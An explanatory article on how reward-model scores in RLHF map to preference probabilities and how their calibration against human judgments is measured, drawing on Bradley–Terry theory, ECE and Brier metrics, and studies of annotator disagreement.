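# Calibration of reward model preference probabilities

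## What does a reward model's win probability mean?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a single score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picked one of two responses to the same prompt, then use its scores to train the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a reward model is trained in the usual way, the difference between two scores also determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match what people actually choose.

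### Preference data and the policy

Each item of preference data has a prompt, two responses and a judgment. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for example, describes how the AI company Anthropic collected these judgments. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two possible replies. (For a second dataset, meant to provoke bad behavior, they chose the more harmful one.) The workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped comparisons at the weakest level and treated all the others as equal. The reward model was therefore trained on hard labels, which record only which response won.

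The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the pipeline around it as three steps: developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model. In that last step the language model is known as the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

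maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy's distribution over responses moves away from the starting model's, and β sets its weight. Its main job is to keep the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is still accurate. The scores enter this objective as quantities, so the size of a gap between two responses can matter as well as its direction.

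### From scores to probabilities

The link between scores and probabilities comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, best known from the ranking of players and teams. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as e^r, with r the score, then for two responses A and B

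P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ), with Δ = r_A − r_B.

The implied win probability is σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the reward margin. Developers fit the scores by minimizing the average of −log σ(Δ) over the training comparisons, where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

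| Reward margin Δ | Implied win probability | Loss if the favored response wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Opposite margins give win probabilities that sum to 1, such as 0.88 for a margin of 2 and 0.12 for a margin of −2. One unit of reward margin equals about 174 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

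Raising the margin from 2 to 4 lowers the loss by about 0.11 when the favored response wins and raises it by about 1.89 when it loses. If a share q of all judgments on a pair go to A, the average loss on that pair is −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ), which is lowest exactly when σ(Δ) = q. This is the justification for reading σ(Δ) as a preference rate. However, it describes the minimum of the loss with many judgments of the pair, and a real reward model is typically trained on each pair only once.

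### Whose preference?

A probability of 0.73 implies that something is random, but the formula doesn't specify what. In the standard interpretation, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the randomness comes from drawing an annotator from a population. Their derivation assumes that every response has a fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and always picks the response with the higher total, and that the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators. The share of annotators who choose A is then exactly σ(Δ), so 0.73 means that 73% of annotators prefer A and the other 27% prefer B.

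The third assumption, that bias differences follow a logistic distribution, determines what probability a given margin stands for. A margin of 1 stands for 0.73 and a margin of 2 for 0.88, but with a standard normal distribution they would stand for 0.84 and 0.98. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic curve's popularity to a better empirical fit in games and to mathematical convenience; it wasn't chosen because preference data required it. They also point out that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the act of comparison, in which case 0.73 could describe a single person who would choose A 73 times in 100. Hard labels with one judgment per pair don't show whether people disagree with each other or each person's own choice varies.

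The population is often narrow, too. In the Anthropic project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their work. The researchers' own choices later agreed with the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time. A reward model calibrated to one of these groups may not be calibrated to the other. Dropping the weakest preferences leaves only comparisons on which a worker had a fairly clear opinion, and a preference rate learned from them may not hold for close comparisons.

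### What shifting and stretching the scores does

Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no win probability, because each margin is a difference between two of those scores and the 10s cancel. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for all responses to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent, and show that they lead to the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective.

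A single score therefore has no probability attached to it. A response with a score of 3 has a win probability of 0.88 against a rival at 1, 0.50 against a rival at 3 and 0.02 against a rival at 7. Descriptions of reward models are often loose on this point. Lambert writes that they output the probability of an input being "of high quality", but adds the necessary qualification that the input is the chosen answer in a pairwise comparison. If every training comparison stays within one prompt, scores for different prompts are not comparable, because the loss does not fix one prompt's scores relative to another's. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting comparisons across prompts as well. Such data would fix the prompts' scores relative to each other and leave only one free constant for the whole model.

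Multiplying every score by 2, by contrast, doubles every margin and changes every probability except 0.5. Suppose a reward model has margins of 0.5, 1 and 2 on three pairs, which imply probabilities of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88. A second reward model whose scores are three times as large prefers the same response in each pair, but its probabilities are 0.82, 0.95 and 0.998.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response that people preferred has the higher score. It depends only on the sign of each margin, so these two models have the same accuracy whatever the human judgments are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, observe that benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy and so ignore how far apart the scores are. One defense is Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model only has to get the order right, and that any order-preserving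 transformation of the true reward is good enough for improving a language model's outputs. That is correct when the scores are used only to pick the best of several candidate responses. It is less convincing for the objective above, which trades the size of a reward gap against the KL penalty.

### Calibration

Suppose a reward model assigns a win probability of 0.9 to the response it favors in each of 100 pairs. If people prefer that response in about 90 of them, the model is calibrated at that level. If they prefer it in 70, the model is overconfident, because its probabilities are further from 0.5 than the human preference rates are. If they prefer it in 97, it is underconfident. A win probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score margin of about 2.2, and a preference rate of 0.7 to a margin of about 0.85, so the overconfident model's margins on these pairs are more than twice as wide as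 they would be if it were calibrated.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, gives the general condition for calibration. For every p between 0 and 1, the first response should win a fraction p of the comparisons in which its predicted win probability is p. Miscalibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins and averages the gaps between predicted probability and observed win frequency. Because the probability that A beats B is one minus the probability that B beats A, a prediction of 0.9 that is too high for A is also a prediction of 0.1 that is too low for B. "Too high" and "too low" are therefore ambiguous for preference probabilities. A model is overconfident when its probabilities are farther from 0.5 than the observed win frequencies, and underconfident when they are closer.

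Calibration is a condition on groups of pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that the probability for any single pair is right. Imagine 100 pairs with a predicted probability of 0.7. On half of them, 90% of people prefer the favored response, and on the other half people split evenly. The average is 70%, so the model is calibrated on this group even though it is wrong about every pair in it. A reward model that gives all responses the same score can also be calibrated. All its probabilities are 0.5, and if the test set contains each pair in both orders, the observed frequency is 0.5 too. This model is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between responses, so a reward model needs accuracy as well as calibration.

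*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model scores four candidate responses and should score the best one highest. It converted the scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings, and found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and benchmark performance. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precisely checkable constraints. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because a small mistake ruins an answer to such a task, so confidence tracks correctness less well. These results measure calibration against an answer key, not against how many people prefer a response. The responses to which a model gives a 90% probability could be the designated best ones 90% of the time without 90% of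 people preferring them.

Calibration would make it possible to translate reward into human preference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that calibration matters because, if the scores are calibrated and a trained policy reliably earns a given reward, people should prefer its responses to a reference model's at a predictable rate. A response scoring one unit above the reference should win about 73% of the time. The argument holds only for people like the original crowdworkers and for scores in the range where someone has checked the calibration.

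A reward model's win probability is different from the confidence that a language model expresses in its own answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied the calibration of that confidence by asking models to rate their certainty from 0 to 10.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A win probability near 0.5 can mean that people are divided over the two responses, or that the reward model has seen too little relevant data to tell which one they would choose. Variation in human judgments is called aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty from limited training data is called epistemic. Collecting more data reduces only the epistemic part. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the aleatoric part from the spread of several annotations of the same item, and the epistemic part from disagreement among several networks trained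 for the same task (an ensemble).

*RewardUQ* uses the standard decomposition, which splits the total variance of a yes-or-no judgment into an epistemic part and an aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the variance of the predicted probability p across plausible versions of the model, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over those versions. If both reward models in an ensemble of two assign 0.5 to a pair, the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. Collecting more comparisons would probably settle the second case, but in the first it would only confirm that people disagree.

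The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the statistical model. With a fixed reward function and the Bradley–Terry formula, the only aleatoric uncertainty is about which response will be preferred given their scores, and any doubt about the scores themselves is epistemic. Some researchers also add random noise to the scores, which moves the probabilities closer to 0.5 as the noise grows. *RewardUQ* uses the simpler model and expresses epistemic uncertainty as an interval around each score. If A's score is between 1.5 and 2.5 and B's is between 0.5 and 1.5, the margin ranges from 0 to 2 and the win probability from 0.50 to 0.88. An ordinary reward model that scored A at 2 and B at 1 would output only a win probability of 0.73.

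## How is calibration measured against human judgments?

To check a reward model's calibration, researchers take comparisons outside its training data, compute the implied win probability for each, and look at which response people preferred. A single comparison ends in either a win or a loss, so it can't show that a probability of 0.8 is wrong. The standard method therefore groups similar predictions into bins.

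### The reliability diagram and ECE

Suppose 100 pairs of responses each have one human judgment. In 60 pairs, the model gives its favored response a probability of about 0.90, and the human judges prefer that response in 45. In the other 40, the probability is about 0.65, and the judges prefer the favored response in 24. Entering each pair in both orders gives 200 entries, which fall into four bins.

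| Predicted probability | Entries | Average prediction | Observed win frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *RewardUQ* describes overconfidence in preference data as a flatter line that lies above the diagonal on the left half of the plot and below it on the right half. Underconfidence produces an S-shaped curve.

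ECE reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the entries:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |observed_b − predicted_b| = (60 · 0.15 + 40 · 0.05 + 40 · 0.05 + 60 · 0.15) / 200 = 0.11.

The win probabilities are off by 11 percentage points on average. ECE uses absolute values, which remove the direction of the error, so an underconfident model could have the same ECE. Only the diagram would show the difference.

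The result also depends on bin width. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins contain few judgments, so their observed frequencies are noisy. If the true preference rate in a bin is 0.7 and the bin contains 25 judgments, the observed frequency will differ from 0.7 by about 0.07 on average by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore have an ECE above zero on a small test set.

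### Why each pair goes in twice

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a chosen response followed by a rejected one. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that computing calibration directly from this format goes wrong because the outcome is always 1. The chosen response won by definition, whatever probability the model gives it.

In the example above, putting every winner first makes the observed frequency 1 in every bin, and the "ECE" is 0.37. A second model that gives 0.75 and 0.60 where the first gave 0.90 and 0.65 matches the human rates exactly, yet its "ECE" is 0.42. The faulty calculation ranks the calibrated model below the overconfident one because it measures only how far the predictions are from 1.

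Shen and colleagues' proposed fix enters each stored pair twice, once with the winner first and label 1, and once with the loser first and label 0. If the model gives the winner 0.9, the entries are a prediction of 0.9 with outcome 1 and a prediction of 0.1 with outcome 0. *RewardUQ* computes its calibration metrics the same way. An older alternative takes the larger of the two probabilities and checks whether that response won. It gives the same overall ECE, but the diagram runs only from 0.5 to 1. Neither method adds evidence, so any error bars for 200 entries made from 100 judgments should be based on a sample size of 100.

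The problem still appears in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which learns rewards for control tasks. The paper says its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range because the second item always wins in the dataset and every label is 1. A half-range diagram can show calibration if its outcomes record whether the model's favored item won, but not if every label is 1.

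### Brier score and log loss

A low ECE does not by itself show that a reward model is useful. If the data includes each response pair in both orders, a useless model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero. In a less extreme case, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in one dataset, and the reward model's ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because its probabilities moved toward 0.5.

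Two other measures avoid this problem by scoring each prediction separately, without bins. For a predicted probability p and an outcome y of 1 or 0,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Log loss is the reward model's usual training loss, computed on held-out comparisons. Both measures are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning their expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. The table compares three models on the 100 pairs above.

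| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.90 and 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.223 | 0.664 |
| Predicts 0.75 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.607 |
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

ECE can't distinguish the calibrated model from the useless one, and it ranks the useless one above the overconfident one. The Brier score and log loss rank all three sensibly. These two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A prediction of 0.99 for a response that loses receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss, and at 0.9999 the penalties are about 1 and 9.2. Log loss is therefore better at detecting a few wildly overconfident predictions, although those few can also dominate the average.

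Neither measure shows how much of a score is due to miscalibration. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that the Brier score doesn't usually reach zero even under perfect calibration. The 0.209 in the table is the score when the probabilities are exactly right but people still disagree. A score of 0.21 could be excellent on contentious pairs and poor on easy ones, so the Brier score is mainly useful for comparing models on the same test set. *RewardUQ* chooses training settings by discarding those with an ECE above 0.05, then ranking the rest by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones.

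### One annotator, a majority or a share of votes

A reliability diagram takes each human judgment as given, but it can estimate the share of annotators who prefer a response even with one judgment per pair, as long as the annotator is drawn at random. Over many pairs where the model gives one response a 0.7 probability of being preferred, the frequency with which that response wins approaches the average share of annotators who would choose it.

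Calibration against a majority vote differs from calibration against individual annotators. Suppose that for every pair in a bin, 70% of annotators would choose A. A single annotator then picks A 70% of the time, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of a very large panel almost always. A model that predicts 0.7 for these pairs is calibrated to individuals but underconfident about majorities, by an amount that depends on how many annotators vote on each pair.

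Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that improving calibration against majority labels can worsen it against individual annotators' labels. They built an artificial classification task in which annotators split 70–30 on one group of items, and adjusted a classifier's confidence to fit the majority labels. Its ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its ECE against the label of a randomly drawn annotator rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The task didn't use preference data, but the same problem arises with response pairs on which people split 70–30.

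The right target for measuring calibration depends on why annotators are used. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes panels whose judgments are the standard, because the goal is to satisfy preferences, from panels that stand in for a correct answer nobody can check directly. Taking the majority label is a sensible way to remove mistakes in the second case. But if the goal is to satisfy preferences and 30% of annotators choose B, they aren't mistaken, and a majority label discards their judgments. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) goes further and argues for comparing predictions with the full distribution of human judgments on each item.

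That requires several votes per item, and a few votes give only a rough estimate. The table assumes a true preference rate of 0.7 and independent votes.

| Votes per pair | Standard error of the share | Chance that all votes agree | Chance that the majority picks the less popular response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% | 16% |
| 25 | 0.09 | about 0% | 2% |

Three votes on a pair can only give shares of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so they can't exactly match a true preference share of 0.7. They also agree a quarter of the time when people are evenly divided, so unanimity isn't strong evidence of a clear preference. If the true share is 0.7, estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes 84 votes. This noise matters a great deal for claims about a particular pair, but less for a reliability diagram, where it averages out over the pairs in each bin. For a diagram, collecting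 one vote each on more pairs works well.

The noise also raises the error of good models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) defines the Brier score as the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and observed vote shares. A model that correctly predicts 0.7 for every pair in the table's example would still score 0.07 with three votes per pair. For a predicted probability p and a vote share s, the average of (p − y)² over the individual votes y equals (p − s)² + s(1 − s). The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the two versions of the Brier score rank models identically when every pair has the same number of votes, but their values aren't comparable.

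Research on how many ratings to collect per item is mostly about testing whether one model beats another, rather than measuring calibration. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make such tests more reproducible than spreading the responses over more items. This result doesn't transfer directly to reliability diagrams, but it suggests that the custom of collecting three to five votes per item has little statistical basis.

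### How often people agree

Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 preference pairs, compared with the 60–75% it cites from other work.

Much of the spread comes from how ties are treated. *MindTailor* (2026) cites human agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, of about 63% with ties and 81% without them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time (interval 30% to 58%, from a small sample), but they avoided opposite verdicts 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry has no ties, so a calibration test needs a rule for handling them. If 40% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B and 40% see no difference, dropping the ties gives A a rate of 0.67, and counting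 each tie as half a win gives 0.60.

Measured disagreement between annotators depends on how it is defined, even on a single dataset. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with two judgments from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, with ties as a possible label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) counted a pair as divided only if annotators preferred different responses, and left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs were divided, as were 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators rated each response separately.

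Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than non-experts do. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) collected expert ratings of responses about mental health and found that differences between the responses accounted for only about 27% of the variance in ratings. The rest came from disagreement between raters and measurement error, and the disagreement followed the experts' different clinical approaches.

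An agreement rate is different from a preference rate. If a share q of people prefer response A to response B, two randomly chosen people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 73% could mean that people split about 84 to 16 on every pair of responses, or that they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A calibrated model that predicted each pair's preference rate exactly would give very different probabilities in these two cases, so a reported agreement rate is no substitute for measuring calibration.

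### The same person, asked again

Some disagreement between people may come from each person judging inconsistently, which can be tested by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants did this after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had originally rated the response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had rated it "slightly better".

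If each choice were an independent draw, a person who picks the favored response 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time. Even a reward model with this person's exact choice probabilities would then predict only 80% of their choices. However, treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives an interval of roughly 57% to 79% for the repeat rate, and they came from only ten people. The study also counts a switch to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, so fewer than 32% may have been real reversals. The task was also unusual, since participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without.

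Other evidence on consistency is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found high rates of inconsistency, including circular preferences, among qualified human evaluators who compared complex, high-quality responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated how similar two responses were gave nearly the same ratings after a substantial delay and with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. The tasks differ, and people may be more consistent when judging similarity than when choosing a favorite.

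### Benchmarks with one correct response

Researchers also measure calibration against an answer key on benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, computes ECE on RewardBench against "ground truth labels" that GPT-4o and humans verified.

Whether a reward model appears calibrated can depend on whether its probabilities are compared with human preferences or verified correctness. For example, people might prefer the verified response in a set of pairs only 75% of the time, perhaps because the other response is more fluent. A model that gives the verified response a probability of 0.75 in every pair is perfectly calibrated to human preferences, but it appears underconfident by 25 percentage points on a benchmark that always labels the verified response as better. For mathematics, correctness may well be the better target.

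With four candidates per prompt, RewardBench 2 needs a different version of the measure. Thies and colleagues use a top-1 ECE, based on the probability that each candidate is the best of the four:

P(i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

The paper prints the formula with the scores in place of their exponentials. That is correct for positive strengths, but Bradley–Terry scores are logarithms of strengths and can be negative. With the exponentials, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Each prompt contributes all four probabilities, with outcome 1 for the designated best response and 0 for the others. The calculation then pools the entries from all prompts into ten equal-width bins and proceeds as before.

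When one of four candidates is the top choice, three quarters of the outcomes are 0, and a model that gives every candidate a probability of 0.25 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A top-1 ECE of 0.05 therefore isn't comparable to a pairwise ECE of 0.05. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated for top choices but not for sub-rankings, such as pairs, and vice versa.

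### Errors that cancel between kinds of prompt

Suppose a reward model assigns its favored response a probability of 0.8 on 100 pairs about mathematics and 100 pairs of short stories. People agree with it on 95 of the mathematics pairs and 65 of the story pairs. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero. But the model is underconfident by 15 points on mathematics and overconfident by 15 points on stories. A developer who used it to train a writing assistant could not detect the overconfidence on stories from the pooled ECE.

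*RewardUQ* computes ECE within each of RewardBench's four categories and then averages the results, which would give 0.15 here. But each category has fewer judgments per bin than the full dataset, so chance inflates its ECE. Splitting by category also helps only if the errors differ between categories, and a model can be overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones within every category.

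Averaging can also hide differences between groups of annotators. Jha examined 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs, but both groups produced the same ranking of six language models. Jha estimates an 86% probability that the rankings would differ with ten models. Reward models train on the labels of individual pairs, where these disagreements don't average out, though Jha did not test the effect on reward models directly.

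## Do predicted probabilities match how often people agree?

Averaged over a whole test set, the probabilities that reward models assign to their favored responses are often close to the rates at which people choose those responses. The probabilities don't match people's choices on pairs where annotators disagree, because they are about as far from 0.5 as on pairs where annotators agree.

### Early results

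Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant includes an early calibration curve for a language reward model. The researchers grouped comparisons by reward margin, plotted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response, and compared the result with the logistic curve. A reward model trained and tested on helpfulness data followed the curve closely. One trained and tested on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, so workers agreed with it a little more often than its margins implied. The test was favorable because the training and test comparisons came from the same project and the researchers had already dropped the weakest preferences.

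Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained a reward model with 417 million parameters, small by today's standards, on about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested it on about 51,000 other Reddit comparisons and on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles, which it had not seen in training. They grouped the predictions into ten bins by the probability given to the favored summary and compared each bin with the human choices. The model was well calibrated on both kinds of text, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

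Good average calibration didn't help much in finding the pairs on which a model was wrong. Gleave and Irving needed true preference rates to study this, so they treated the predictions of a reward model trained on all the human data as the truth. They sampled artificial labels from those predictions and trained an ensemble on part of the data. Disagreement within the ensemble had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the actual error on each pair (1 would mean identical ordering).

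They also used the 417-million-parameter model to choose which 4,096 comparisons to train it on. Choosing the pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5 was no better than choosing at random. They guess that human judgments are noisy on many of these pairs, so one more label teaches the model little. If they're right, some of the probabilities near 0.5 did reflect real variation in human judgment, at least for summaries.

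### Recent models and answer keys

*RewardUQ* reports newer results for four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons labeled by AI. On RewardBench, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 with both a 0.6-billion-parameter and a 4-billion-parameter base model. The smaller model's probabilities were concentrated around 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident.

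A model with an ECE just under 0.1 can still make sizable errors. If a model always gave its favored response a probability of 0.80 when the true rate was 0.70, its ECE would be 0.1 and its reward margins would be about 64% too wide. The researchers had also screened out training settings with a high ECE, so the results describe models chosen partly for being calibrated. Choosing settings by accuracy alone might give less calibrated probabilities from the same base models.

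The paper also reports calibration errors below 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds that each method places around a win probability. This is much easier to achieve than an ordinary ECE below 0.01, because a lower bound counts as wrong only if it is above the observed frequency, and an upper bound only if it is below. A method that always output the range from 0 to 1 would have an error of zero.

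*RewardUQ* also attributes the diminishing benefit of larger models to their greater overconfidence. This seems to conflict with the calibration plots, but the paper compares model sizes using a score for confident right and wrong predictions, which counts a prediction as confident when the uncertainty intervals around the two responses' rewards don't overlap. Those intervals can be too narrow even when the model's win probabilities are reasonable.

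Thies and colleagues found that calibration correlated most strongly with the overall RewardBench 2 leaderboard score. Among the individual categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting responses that don't address the question.

Part of this correlation could come from how the benchmark works. Suppose a model's scores are so far apart that one of the four candidates always gets a probability near 1 and the others get probabilities near 0. If the model picks the designated best response on a fraction a of prompts, its top-1 ECE is (1 − a)/2, which is 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.10 at 80%. Among models this overconfident, accuracy alone determines ECE, so a more accurate model gets a lower ECE even though its confidence is still near 1 whether it is right or wrong. The correlation in the study was imperfect, so the leaderboard models can't all be like this, but a low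 ECE on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model's confidence varies sensibly from pair to pair.

RewardBench 2 has a category for ambiguity, called Ties, in which prompts such as a request to name a color of the rainbow have several equally correct answers. Thies and colleagues left it out because their measure requires a single best response. Even a good result on Ties would not show how a reward model handles human disagreement, because the correct answers are equally good by the benchmark's standard, whereas people who disagree about two responses each think one is better.

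### What annotators disagree about

Testing calibration on pairs that annotators disagree on requires the individual votes, which public datasets had usually merged into one label or never collected. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs because its creators removed those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues restored them, bringing the total to about 12,000. The filtered version therefore lacks many of the pairs on which a reward model's overconfidence would be easiest to see.

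MultiPref's annotators marked each preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, the researchers had to infer preferences from separate 1-to-5 ratings, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. This difference in rating method, as well as the prompts, may partly explain why HelpSteer2 has a lower share of divided pairs (24%, against 39% in MultiPref).

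To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
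| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The two remaining categories each account for 5% or less. In one typical pair, both responses answer whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. In another, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and one response describes the server while the other shows a command prompt.

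The samples are small, so a gap of ten points between the datasets could easily be chance. The labelers also agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, style and interpretation clearly matter more than mistakes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements.

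Most of the dissenting votes are therefore preferences that a calibrated probability should reflect, not mistakes that a majority label would usefully remove.

### Confidence on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was trained on the majority label for each pair, and the other on every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to whichever response it scored higher, whether or not annotators preferred that response.

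| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators see a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly divided | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All test pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

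In the first row, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. The strongly divided pairs are the divided pairs in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

On MultiPref, both models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were 3 or 4 percentage points less confident on divided pairs. In all four columns, the probabilities were slightly higher on strongly divided pairs than on divided pairs in general, although they were expected to be lower. That increase could be chance, because MultiPref has only 74 strongly divided pairs and HelpSteer2 has only 69.

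All four models were noticeably less confident when most annotators saw no difference between the responses. Reward models can therefore detect, to some extent, when two responses are similar in quality, but they are much worse at detecting when two quite different responses each have supporters. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, a calibrated model would assign probabilities near 0.5 in both situations.

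The researchers found the same pattern in Bradley–Terry models and in models they trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings directly. With merged labels, the directly trained models' average predicted gap was 0.81 points on agreed pairs, 0.41 on ties, 0.71 on divided pairs and 0.83 on strongly divided ones.

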